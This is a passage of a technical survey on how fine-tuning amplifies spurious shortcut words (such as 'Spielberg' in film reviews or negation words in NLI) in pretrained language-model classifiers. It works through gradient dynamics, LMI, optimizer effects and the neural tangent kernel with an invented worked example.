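# How fine-tuning strengthens spurious shortcut words in pretrained language models

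## Shortcut words, fine-tuning and what counts as amplification

A shortcut word predicts the label in a text classifier's training data but does not determine it. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and the sentence "Spielberg is a good director." The word "good" is genuine because its meaning bears on the label. The name "Spielberg" predicts a positive label if reviewers in the training data happened to like his films, but it predicts little or nothing in restaurant reviews. The paper also describes a classifier that marked a review as positive although the reviewer, after some praise for Spielberg's storytelling, found the film a letdown. That review also contains the word "great", so we can't tell from this mistake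 alone which word caused it.

Developers usually make such classifiers by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model that has already learned from a large body of text and training it further on labelled examples of one task. The resulting classifier often relies on shortcut words, and researchers disagree about what in training causes this.

Whether a word is genuine or a shortcut depends on the task. "Delicious" is genuine in restaurant reviews but nearly useless in film reviews, so a word is not a shortcut just because it fails to carry over to another dataset.

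### How a language model becomes a classifier

Pretraining needs no labels. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) pretrained a model of the same name on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. It picked 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words), hid most of those, and trained the model to predict the picked tokens from the text on both sides. In the smaller version of BERT, each token has a vector, a list of 768 numbers, which twelve layers revise in turn. At each layer a token's vector takes in information from the other tokens, so by the last layer the vector for "Spielberg" reflects the sentence around it. BERT also adds a token at the start of every input, and that token's final vector, $h$, serves as a summary of the whole text.

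A classification head turns the summary into a prediction. The head is a matrix $W$ with one row per label, and multiplying it by $h$ gives one score per label, $z = Wh$. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss $L$ averages the negative logarithm of the probability that each of the $N$ training examples gives to its true label:

$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}},\qquad L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i).$$

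A review whose true label gets probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one whose true label gets 0.1 adds about 2.3. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each weight, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Devlin and colleagues updated all the weights, 110 million in the smaller model, over three passes through the data. Any change that raises the probability of the right label lowers the loss, whether it alters how the model uses "good" or how it uses "Spielberg".

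BERT and its successor RoBERTa are encoders: every token can draw on the text both before and after it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this design as a way to classify in a single pass. Large language models such as Llama read from left to right and are pretrained to predict the next token. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compares two ways to turn such a model into a classifier. In the first, the developer attaches a head to the last token's vector, much as with BERT. In the second, the developer puts the text into a prompt, gives each class a short name such as a capital letter, and trains the model to produce the right name, with the cross-entropy loss on those label tokens alone. *Koa-decision* (2026) limits the answer to one output token. A model that answers with a label token needs no new head, so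 it can answer before any fine-tuning, and those answers give a baseline for measuring what fine-tuning changed.

Yousefiramandi and Cooney used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for both designs. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. This limits the weight change, $\Delta W$ (a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before it), to a few directions. They trained as few as 12 million weights for one Llama model with 3.2 billion.

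### Shortcut words in real datasets

Some of the best-documented shortcut words come from natural language inference (NLI), where a classifier decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers wrote a hypothesis of each kind for each premise. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that many workers wrote contradictions by negating something, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. In SNLI, "cat" was another such sign, probably because so many premises described pictures of dogs.

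Gururangan and colleagues call these patterns annotation artifacts. A simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis, which is not enough to do the task, chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common label scores about 35%. No single word accounts for this, since each of the five words most typical of contradiction in MultiNLI appears in at most 7.6% of the contradictions. Deleting the examples that contain these artifacts is not a simple fix, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, and it would then predict those instead.

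An aligned example is a training example whose shortcut points to the right label, such as a contradiction containing "never". A counterexample is one whose shortcut points to the wrong label. Counterexamples can be scarce. In the MultiNLI training set that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses, about 0.7% of examples (1,521 of 206,175) combine a negation word with entailment.

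In toxic-comment datasets, the shortcut words are often names for groups of people. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments in a Wikipedia dataset but in 0.5% of comments overall. Early classifiers trained on these data gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Those classifiers were convolutional networks, not pretrained language models, so they show that a model can learn the shortcut from such data, but not how fine-tuning affects it. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) reports a similar error, a toxicity probability of 0.85 for a sentence that objects to disrespect towards gay people.

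Even the most ordinary words carry some signal about a text's label. In *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022) reduced texts to their stop words (such as "and", "of" and "the"), shuffled them, and fine-tuned BERT on the result. Each of the six datasets had two equally common labels, so guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | Accuracy with full text (%) | Accuracy with shuffled stop words only (%) |
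|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 94.2 | 68.7 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 85.2 | 60.5 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 92.4 | 60.3 |
| Twitter emotions | 98.4 | 57.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.6 | 77.3 |
| BoolQ yes/no questions | 66.9 | 63.1 |

Some of this signal may not be spurious. The stop-word list includes "not" and "no", which can indicate a review's sentiment even out of order. A classifier that also sees more informative words may leave most of the signal unused. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on full IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words, it scored 57.7%, compared with 68.7% when it was trained on stop words alone. They describe the stop-word bias of the model trained on full reviews as mild.

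Word overlap is a different kind of shortcut from single words, though studies often treat the two together. An NLI classifier may assume that a premise entails any hypothesis built from the premise's own words, and so wrongly conclude from "The doctor was paid by the actor" that the doctor paid the actor. The cue is a relation between two sentences, which the model has to compare to detect it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Results about overlap may not apply to single words, because a pretrained model may pick up one cue more easily than the other.

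### Measuring how strongly a word is tied to a label

A common measure is local mutual information (LMI). For a word $w$ and a label $y$,

$$\mathrm{LMI}(w,y)=p(w,y)\,\log\frac{p(y\mid w)}{p(y)}.$$

The logarithm compares how common the label is when the word is present with how common it is overall. It is zero if the word carries no information about the label and negative if the word makes the label less likely. The factor $p(w,y)$ weights the logarithm by how often the word and label occur together.

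In the counts by Dixon and colleagues, "gay" is six times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall, and "queer" is five times as frequent (0.30% against 0.06%), so the logarithms of these ratios are close, at 1.79 and 1.61. But "gay" occurs in ten times as many toxic comments as "queer", so the weighting makes its LMI with the toxic label about eleven times as large. This weighting suits the study of training, since a frequent word takes part in more updates. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) uses LMI to study how early in training shortcuts appear, and finds mostly stop words, negation words, punctuation and numbers at the top of the ranking.

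LMI is a statistic of the dataset, so a high value does not show that a trained model uses the word. It can also be as high for "excellent" as for a shortcut word. In MultiNLI, the odds of contradiction are about ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no" as they are without this pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found that neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. RoBERTa also showed no measurable reliance on three other signs of contradiction that BERT used, although both models had learned from the same data.

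### Three quantities that share the name "gradient"

Claims that a shortcut "has a large gradient" can refer to any of three quantities, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

The parameter gradient of one example is the derivative of that example's loss $\ell_i$ with respect to the weights, $g_i=\nabla_W \ell_i$. It gives the change that this review alone would make to the model.

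*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the weight change as proportional to the sum of the parameter gradients over the whole dataset, $\Delta W\propto\sum_i g_i$. This is a simplification, because the weights change between updates and each new gradient depends on the current weights. If "Spielberg" appears in fifty positive and fifty negative reviews, large individual gradients may nearly cancel in the sum, while a hundred small gradients that all point the same way add up.

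The input gradient is the derivative of the model's output, or of its loss, with respect to a word's input vector, with the weights held fixed. Researchers use it to estimate how much a word influences a prediction. Du and colleagues use integrated gradients, which average the input gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. Such estimates need checking, since common methods can highlight different words in the same sentence. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) illustrates this with a BERT sentiment classifier.

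A toy classifier with a single weight $v$ shows how much the input gradient and the parameter gradient can differ. When a review contains "Spielberg", the score for "positive" is $v$ and the probability of a positive label is $p=1/(1+e^{-v})$. The input gradient, which is the derivative of the score with respect to the word's presence, is $v$. The parameter gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight, is $p-1$ for a positive review. At the start of training $v=0$, so the input gradient is zero and the parameter gradient is −0.5, its largest magnitude in the run. Once training has raised $v$ to 4, the input gradient is 4 and the parameter gradient is about −0.02.

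A word can have high attribution after training even if its gradient was small throughout. Its weight may have grown through many small steps in the same direction. In a pretrained model, much of that weight may have existed before fine-tuning, or fine-tuning may have changed only the head, which now uses a distinction the encoder already made to predict the label.

### Amplification and its tests

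Amplification is the increase in a model's reliance on a shortcut word during fine-tuning. It equals $R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}}$, where $R$ is the model's score on a stated test of that reliance. Testing only the fine-tuned classifier for reliance on a word such as "Spielberg" gives only $R_{\text{after}}$, so it can't show amplification.

A shortcut word's effect before fine-tuning is easy to measure in a large language model that answers with a label token, because the experimenter can give the model the same prompt before and after. An encoder has no such baseline. Its classification head starts from random weights, and Devlin and colleagues note that BERT's summary vector is not a meaningful sentence representation until fine-tuning. The experimenter must build a "before" model, for example by training a head on a frozen encoder, and the measured amplification then depends on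 how good that head is. In both kinds of model, fine-tuning also tends to make predictions on its task more confident, so the effect of every informative word can grow, including that of a genuine word such as "good". Unless the experimenter compares the shortcut with a genuine word, this general rise in confidence can look like increased reliance on the shortcut in particular.

The most direct way to measure $R$ is to insert, remove or replace the word. Dixon and colleagues put different identity terms into the same sentence templates and compared the error rates. Wang and colleagues swapped suspected shortcuts for near-synonyms. In one product review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite examples to remove the suspected pattern while keeping the label correct, then measured how much the probability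 of the label associated with the pattern fell. In an audit of 100 rewrites, 94 kept the right label. But an edit rarely changes only one thing. Ravuru and Srivastava often removed several patterns at once, so they treat the measured effect as an upper limit on each pattern's contribution. Synonym swaps can instead underestimate the model's reliance on a word, since a model that relies on "film" may rely just as much on "movie", in which case the swap doesn't change the prediction.

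The group gap, accuracy on aligned examples minus accuracy on counterexamples, can be measured without editing any text. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, reports a similar measure for CivilComments, a set of online comments grouped by the identity they mention and by whether they are toxic. A fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was right on 92.2% of comments on average but on only 56.0% in the worst group. Shortcut words are not the only possible cause of such a gap, since counterexamples may be harder or have less reliable labels. In a non-text example from *WILDS*, which used New York police-stop data, accuracy differed widely between race groups. The differences remained after the researchers trained models specifically on the groups with the worst results, and they suspected that noisier data was the cause.

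Challenge sets consist of examples written so that the shortcut fails. The best known is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built from templates to test for reliance on word overlap and two stricter forms of it. BERT was nearly always right where overlap gave the correct answer, but mostly scored under 10% where it did not, while guessing would score 50%. It scored 0% when the subject and object were swapped and 39% on sentences such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", from which it does not follow that the actor saw the doctor. Failure on HANS may mean that a model follows the overlap rule, that it cannot represent the relevant grammar, or that training on MultiNLI did too little to make it use the grammar it can represent. McCoy and colleagues lean towards the last explanation for BERT, which does well on other tests of syntax. HANS is also only an indirect test for shortcut words.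 Du and colleagues found that weakening a model's reliance on single words raised its HANS score too, so a better score could reflect less reliance on either single words or overlap.

Which model does better can depend on the test. Ravuru and Srivastava's ordinarily fine-tuned RoBERTa scored about 74% on HANS, against about 52% for BERT, but 55.7% in the worst group of CivilComments, against 59.0% for BERT.

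### Four views of the cause

One view is that shortcuts produce larger parameter gradients than the task does. Comparing the two requires splitting each example's gradient into a shortcut part and a task part, which *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* assumes is possible. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, propose that the model's response to shortcuts lies in the weaker singular directions of $\Delta W$, the components that come last when the matrix is split into parts ordered from strongest to weakest. Others argue that gradient descent learns the shortcut first and that this holds back other features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the shortcut takes priority in a toy problem. The remaining view is that pretraining largely determines how much a model relies on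 shortcuts, through extractability, meaning how easily a feature can be read from the model's internal representations. Liusie and colleagues cite work by Lovering and others in which models relied on spurious features that were easy to extract.

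## How gradient updates strengthen a word that predicts the label

All four views start from the same update rule. The simplest model that shows it is a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and extends the earlier toy classifier from one weight to a weight $\theta_w$ for each word $w$. The score $s$ of a review is the sum of its words' weights, and the probability of a positive label is again $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. If $y$ is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one, the cross-entropy loss on that review is

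$$\ell=-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-y)/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$. Their product is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}=p-y.$$

This is the residual, the predicted probability minus the true label. A positive review has a residual of −0.1 if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and −0.9 if the model gives it 0.1. The score includes $\theta_w$ only when the review contains $w$, so the gradient on $\theta_w$ over the whole training set is the sum of the residuals of the reviews that contain the word:

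$$G_w=\sum_{i:\,w\in x_i}(p_i-y_i).$$

Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of $G_w$ from $\theta_w$, so a negative $G_w$ raises the weight. The formula doesn't use the word's meaning, so a shortcut word and a genuine word that appeared in exactly the same reviews would get the same update.

### A frequent shortcut and a more reliable genuine word

Take an invented training set of 1,000 reviews, half of them positive. "Spielberg" appears in 200 reviews, of which 180 are positive and 20 negative. "Excellent" appears in 60, all positive. With every weight at zero, every prediction is 0.5, so each positive review has a residual of −0.5 and each negative one +0.5. The sums are

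$$G_{\text{Spielberg}}=180(-0.5)+20(0.5)=-80,\qquad G_{\text{excellent}}=60(-0.5)=-30.$$

The first step therefore raises the weight of "Spielberg" 2.7 times as much as that of "excellent", although "excellent" is the more reliable word. The 20 counterexamples have little effect at this step, since deleting them would only change the gradient for "Spielberg" from −80 to −90. Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) derive a related result in *When majority rules, minority loses*. They show that when one group far outnumbers another in the data, a model trained on all of it ends up close to one that neglects the minority's features.

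LMI ranks the two words in the same order. With shares of the 1,000 reviews as probabilities, it is $0.18\log(0.9/0.5)=0.106$ nats for "Spielberg" and $0.06\log(1/0.5)=0.042$ nats for "excellent" (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). Du and colleagues instead divide the counts by the number of distinct words in the training set, which changes the scale but not the ranking. Ranking words by the share of their reviews that are positive would put "excellent" ahead, at 1 against 0.9. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) uses LMI because that share favours rare phrases. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) argues that LMI favours frequent phrases, and puts frequency on a logarithmic scale. This brings phrases such as "nobody has" into its top 15 for contradiction. The logarithmic version may be better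 for finding shortcuts by eye, but ordinary LMI should predict the first gradient better.

Even ordinary LMI is only a rough guide to the size of the first gradient. A word in 600 of the reviews, 310 of them positive, would have a first gradient of −10 and an LMI of 0.010. A word in 18 reviews, all positive, would have a slightly smaller gradient, −9, but a higher LMI, 0.012.

How much signal a real dataset offers depends on how people collected it. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset whose claims crowd workers wrote by altering other claims. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* trained a classifier on FEVER that saw only the claim, not the evidence. It scored 57.3% with pretrained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones, while always guessing one label scores 33.3%. Most of the advantage over guessing therefore came from the training data rather than the pretrained vectors. *AmbiFC*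 (2021) took its claims from real questions, and a classifier that saw only the claim scored 62.2% there, barely above the 60.5% for always guessing the most common label.

Models usually train on small random batches, which adds noise to these sums. With batches of 32 reviews from the invented set, about half contain no counterexample to "Spielberg", so any update they make to the word's weight raises it. About one batch in seven doesn't contain "excellent".

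### The gradients after the shortcut has grown

Now set the weight of "Spielberg" to 2 and leave the rest at zero. Every review with the name gets a probability of 0.881. The residuals of the 180 aligned examples shrink to 0.119 in size, while those of the 20 counterexamples grow to 0.881. The two groups nearly cancel:

$$G_{\text{Spielberg}}=180(-0.119)+20(0.881)\approx-3.8.$$

The change also affects "excellent". Suppose 40 of the 60 reviews that contain "excellent" also contain "Spielberg". The model already gives those 40 the right label with some confidence, so the gradient on "excellent" shrinks from −30 to $40(-0.119)+20(-0.5)\approx-14.8$, although its weight has not changed. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) is named after this effect, in which an example that one feature already fits contributes less to the gradients on other features.

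| Weight of "Spielberg" | Weight of "excellent" | Summed gradient on "Spielberg" | Summed gradient on "excellent" | Residual of a "Spielberg" counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −80 | −30 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −3.8 | −14.8 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.2 | −3.1 | 0.881 |

Which word has the larger gradient depends on the stage of training and on whether gradients are summed over the data or measured for individual reviews. At the start, "Spielberg" has a much larger summed gradient, but the two words' gradients in individual reviews are the same size because every residual is the same size. Once the shortcut has grown, "excellent" has the larger sum, and the largest individual gradients come from the counterexamples, which push the weight of "Spielberg" down. A study that reports large gradients on examples with a shortcut may therefore be measuring updates that weaken the shortcut.

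In the last row the sum for "Spielberg" has changed sign, so training now lowers its weight. Of the positive "Spielberg" reviews, 40 also contain "excellent", which leaves 140 positive and 20 negative reviews that don't. If the model had weights only for these two words and training never stopped, the weight of "Spielberg" would settle at $\log(140/20)\approx1.95$, compared with $\log(180/20)\approx2.20$ without "excellent". The weight of "excellent" would grow without limit, since no negative review contains it.

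A short training run would therefore produce a model that relies mainly on the name. If each step uses all 1,000 reviews and a learning rate of 10 on the average loss, then after five steps "Spielberg" has a weight of 1.69 and "excellent" 0.84. With more training on the same data, "excellent" overtakes "Spielberg" after nearly 30 steps.

### Training the head and the word vectors together

In a neural classifier each word has a vector $e_w$, and a head $v$ reads the result. The simplest version of this adds up the word vectors:

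$$s=v\cdot\sum_{w\in x}e_w.$$

The product $v\cdot e_w$ now does the job of the single weight $\theta_w$. The gradients of the summed loss $L$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_w}=G_w\,v,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}=\sum_w G_w\,e_w.$$

Both gradients contain the same sum of residuals, which is scaled by the head in the gradient on a word vector and by the word vectors in the gradient on the head. At the start of the example, a head of length 0.1 gives a gradient of length 8 on the vector for "Spielberg". With the same reviews and residuals, a head of length 1 gives a gradient of length 80. A longer word vector likewise gives a larger gradient on the head, so when either one grows, the other's gradient grows too.

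With very small steps, the word's effective weight changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_w}{dt}=-G_w\,\lVert v\rVert^2-\sum_u G_u\,(e_u\cdot e_w).$$

The first term is the evidence from the reviews that contain $w$, scaled by the squared length of the head. The remaining terms come from updates to the head. Any word $u$ with a vector similar to that of $w$ also changes the weight of $w$ through these terms.

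Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, solved these dynamics for a small network with two trained layers, in the case where all examples of a class are identical. Confidence in the right label barely moves at first, then rises quickly, then levels off as the residuals shrink. A class twice as common as the other reaches a given confidence in about half the time, other things equal. With some starting weights, the network gets stuck at a probability of 0.5 and never learns the class. A model with one weight per word has neither the slow start nor this failure.

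The words also share the head. Once the head and the word vectors point the same way, "Spielberg" adds the most to the head's length, and a longer head also increases the gradient on the vector for "excellent". So early in training, the shortcut can help the model learn the genuine word faster. It slows that learning only later, once the residuals on reviews containing both words have shrunk.

In *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025) show that the counting result holds in a model closer to a transformer. Their model has a single attention layer, which takes a weighted average of the word vectors instead of a plain sum. The word vectors start random and the head stays fixed. They prove that, up to a small error, the first gradient step moves each word's vector along the head in proportion to its signed count (its occurrences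 in positive texts minus those in negative texts). For the invented example, the signed counts are 160 and 60, the same ratio as 80 to 30. The attention weights hardly change in this step, and the model learns to attend to the predictive words only later in training.

The result about the first step holds for any dataset, but the proof about attention assumes that each text contains exactly one predictive word and that this word is never wrong. The proof therefore doesn't cover "Spielberg", which has 20 counterexamples. Wu and colleagues also trained their model on IMDB and Yelp reviews until it converged, and found that the more positive the reviews containing a word were, the more closely its vector aligned with the head. They measured positivity as the difference between the positive and negative shares of a word's occurrences, which would be 0.8 for "Spielberg" and 1 for "excellent" no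 matter how often each word appears. Their results support the link between a word's label and the direction of its vector, but don't test whether a frequent word is strengthened more than a more reliable one.

### What changes in a transformer

In any network, the parameter gradient of one review is its residual times the derivative of its score with respect to the weights, $g_i=(p_i-y_i)\nabla_W s_i$. A small update on review $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, therefore changes the score of another review $j$ by about

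$$\Delta s_j\approx-\eta\,(p_i-y_i)\,\nabla_W s_i\cdot\nabla_W s_j.$$

In the bag-of-words model, the dot product at the end is the number of distinct words the two reviews share. In a transformer, most weights are shared across all words, so the product can be large even when the reviews have no important word in common. Training on praise for Spielberg may also raise the scores of reviews about Scorsese.

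*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the gradient for a classifier with any number of labels. It has the same form, with the gradient on each label's row of the head equal to that label's residual times the input. In BERT that input is the summary vector, so the head picks up whatever the summary vectors of the "Spielberg" reviews have in common, which could be the name, the genre or the way people write about famous directors.

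A pretrained model also starts with word vectors learned in pretraining rather than random ones. If its vectors for "excellent", "superb" and "wonderful" are nearly the same, their gradients add up in the head. Three such words with gradients of −30 each total −90, which is larger in magnitude than the −80 for "Spielberg". Genuine words have many near-synonyms, so pretraining could cancel the shortcut's advantage in frequency. It could also add to that advantage if the names of popular directors have similar vectors too.

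The gradients also depend on the model's predictions before fine-tuning. An encoder with a new head starts near 0.5, as in the example, but the random head sends arbitrary gradients back into the word vectors. Du and colleagues protected BERT from these by freezing it for the first of their six passes through the data. A large language model that answers with a label token may already recognize "excellent" as praise. Suppose it predicts 0.95 for every review with that word and 0.5 for all others. The gradient on "excellent" then starts at only −3, while the gradient on "Spielberg" starts at −62. This case is extreme because a model that recognizes "excellent" as praise will recognize most other praise too. Its residuals would then be small on most reviews, and the shortcut could gain strength only from reviews the model predicts poorly.

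Some evidence suggests that pretrained encoders learn fastest from examples with label-predicting words. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied a Chinese dataset of 238,766 question pairs, labelled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. They counted a word as biased if it occurred in at least three examples and at least 80% of these had the same label. For instance, the word for "handy" occurred in 35 examples, 33 of which had the same label. About 41% of the training examples contained a biased word. When they fine-tuned BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa on these examples first, the loss fell faster than with a random order. When they put these examples last, the loss fell more slowly until the model reached them.

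The bag-of-words model predicts this, but examples with biased words may be easier for unrelated reasons. The threshold is also loose. If the two labels were equally common, a word that occurred in exactly three examples and had no real link to either label would still have a one in four chance of qualifying.

### How Adam changes the comparison

Developers rarely fine-tune language models with plain gradient descent. They normally use Adam or its variant AdamW, which choose a separate step size for each parameter. For a parameter with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, Adam keeps a running average $m_t$ of the gradient and a running average $u_t$ of its square, corrects both for having started at zero, and makes the update

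$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat u_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. As Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, point out, the first step depends only on the gradient's sign, because a number divided by its own size is 1 or −1. In the invented example, gradients of −80 and −30 lead to the same first step.

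In later steps, the update size depends on how consistent the gradient is from batch to batch. If the predictions stayed at 0.5 and each batch had 32 reviews, the average Adam step would be about 0.91 times the learning rate for "Spielberg" and 0.82 times for "excellent". The shortcut's advantage would shrink from 2.7 times to 1.1 times. With the weight of "Spielberg" at 2 and long-run averages taken at that weight, the average steps would be about 0.16 and 0.75 times the learning rate. The step for "Spielberg" would be smaller because the counterexamples would then have large residuals of the opposite sign to the aligned examples, making its gradient inconsistent.

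Kunstner and colleagues found a related effect when they trained a small GPT-2 model to predict the next word. Plain gradient descent made little progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on both rare and common words. They also proved, for a simplified problem, that a label's frequency affects the speed of gradient descent but not that of sign descent, a simplified version of Adam. These results concern the words a model has to predict, whereas this section concerns input words. The researchers mention rare input words only as a possible further source of difficulty. For input words with one weight each, frequency still gives some advantage under Adam. If a word is so rare that most batches lack it, its average step shrinks in proportion to the square root of its frequency rather than to the frequency itself.

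So Adam should weaken a shortcut that owes its lead to frequency. It should help a shortcut that is rarer than the genuine words. Vasudeva and colleagues compared the two optimizers when fine-tuning BERT on two datasets with shortcut words, and Adam did better in the worst group on both:

| Dataset | Optimizer | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | SGD | 80.2 | 54.4 |
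| MultiNLI | Adam | 81.8 | 67.2 |
| CivilComments | SGD | 73.0 | 43.7 |
| CivilComments | Adam | 83.7 | 69.6 |

SGD is gradient descent on random batches. The MultiNLI result is more convincing because the averages are close but the worst groups are 13 points apart. On CivilComments, the SGD model was also much worse on average, so it may simply have learned the task less well. Neither comparison shows that rescaling rare words' gradients causes the difference.

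Adam does not always help. In a toy problem with two features, *Gradient Starvation* found that a network trained with Adam still used only one of them. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) tested optimizers on digit images with a spurious pixel and found that SGD could do better than both Adam and Muon, a newer optimizer. As the pixel got brighter, Muon overtook SGD.

Adam also rescales each parameter separately. In the bag-of-words model each word has its own parameter, but a transformer spreads a word over many parameters that it shares with other words. Treny Ortega (2026), in *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, tested the effect of spreading in a small network trained to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2. Some extra inputs carried a shortcut that was right 95% of the time, with the same total strength whether it occupied 4 inputs or 196. Treny Ortega then reversed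 the shortcut at test time and compared networks with equal training loss. AdamW was 29.9 percentage points more accurate than SGD when the shortcut occupied 4 inputs, and 22.9 points less accurate when it occupied 196. SGD did equally well in both cases.

The reversal seems to be caused by how AdamW shrinks weights during training, because Adam with an ordinary penalty on large weights showed no clear reversal. The task involved no text, so it doesn't show whether a word like "Spielberg" behaves more like the concentrated shortcut or the spread-out one.

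### Limits of the bag-of-words model

With one weight per word, the loss has no separate local minima where training can get stuck. The order in which the model learns the words affects the result of a short run, but this effect disappears with enough training. That isn't guaranteed in a deep network, where learning the shortcut first may shape what the layers represent from then on. The bag-of-words model has no layers, so it can't show this effect or which layer of a transformer changes.

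It also cannot learn combinations of words. Suppose that "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" are equally common in the training data, and that the label always follows their meaning. Then "good", "bad" and "not" each appear in as many positive reviews as negative ones, so the first gradient on each of them is zero, while the first gradient on "Spielberg" is not. A network with hidden layers can learn the combinations, but it first has to form hidden features that represent them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* concerns a toy version of this situation.

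## The view that shortcuts receive larger gradients than the task

In the invented set of film reviews, "Spielberg" has a larger first gradient than "excellent" because it appears in more reviews. Some researchers think this is typical, and that fine-tuning strengthens shortcuts because shortcuts produce larger parameter gradients than the genuine task does. They argue that shortcuts are frequent and improbable under the pretrained model, and that they can predict the training labels better than a noisy genuine feature.

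### Frequent features and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel $K$ contains the dot product $\nabla_W s_i\cdot\nabla_W s_j$ for every pair of training examples, which measures how strongly an update on one example affects the other's score. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) use it in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* to explain why networks learn common shortcuts quickly.

An eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern over the training examples that the kernel only rescales, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. One such pattern might be high for every review that mentions Spielberg and zero for the rest. Let $Y$ be the list of labels, coded as 1 and −1, and let $f(t)$ be the list of the network's outputs after training for time $t$ with learning rate $\eta$. If the outputs start at zero and the loss is squared error, the part of the remaining error that follows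 pattern $v_i$ is

$$\langle v_i,\,Y-f(t)\rangle=e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i,\,Y\rangle.$$

Doubling the eigenvalue halves the time needed to remove a given share of the error. This law is exact only if the kernel stays fixed during training, as it does in an infinitely wide network and in the bag-of-words model. The law is at best an approximation for a fine-tuned transformer.

On the invented reviews, a bag-of-words model with weights only for "Spielberg" and "excellent" has a kernel with two nonzero eigenvalues, about 211 and 49. The pattern with the larger eigenvalue is mostly "Spielberg", with "excellent" contributing about a quarter as much. When training has removed 99% of the error along that pattern, 34% of the error along the other remains.

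In this model the labels have no effect on the eigenvalues. They would be the same if half of the reviews containing "Spielberg" were negative, and a word like "the", present in all 1,000 reviews, would produce a far larger eigenvalue even though it doesn't predict the label. The gradient along a pattern is its remaining error times the square root of its eigenvalue. A frequent shortcut that predicts the label therefore has a large gradient at the start, but that gradient also decays sooner than the others.

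Lim and colleagues prove a more general version for linear networks trained on data that form clusters. Cluster $k$ holds a share $\pi_k$ of the examples and has mean $\mu_k$, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. If the means are perpendicular to each other, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction and the weight on that direction after training are, up to sign,

$$\lambda_k=\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2,\qquad w_k=\frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sigma^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}.$$

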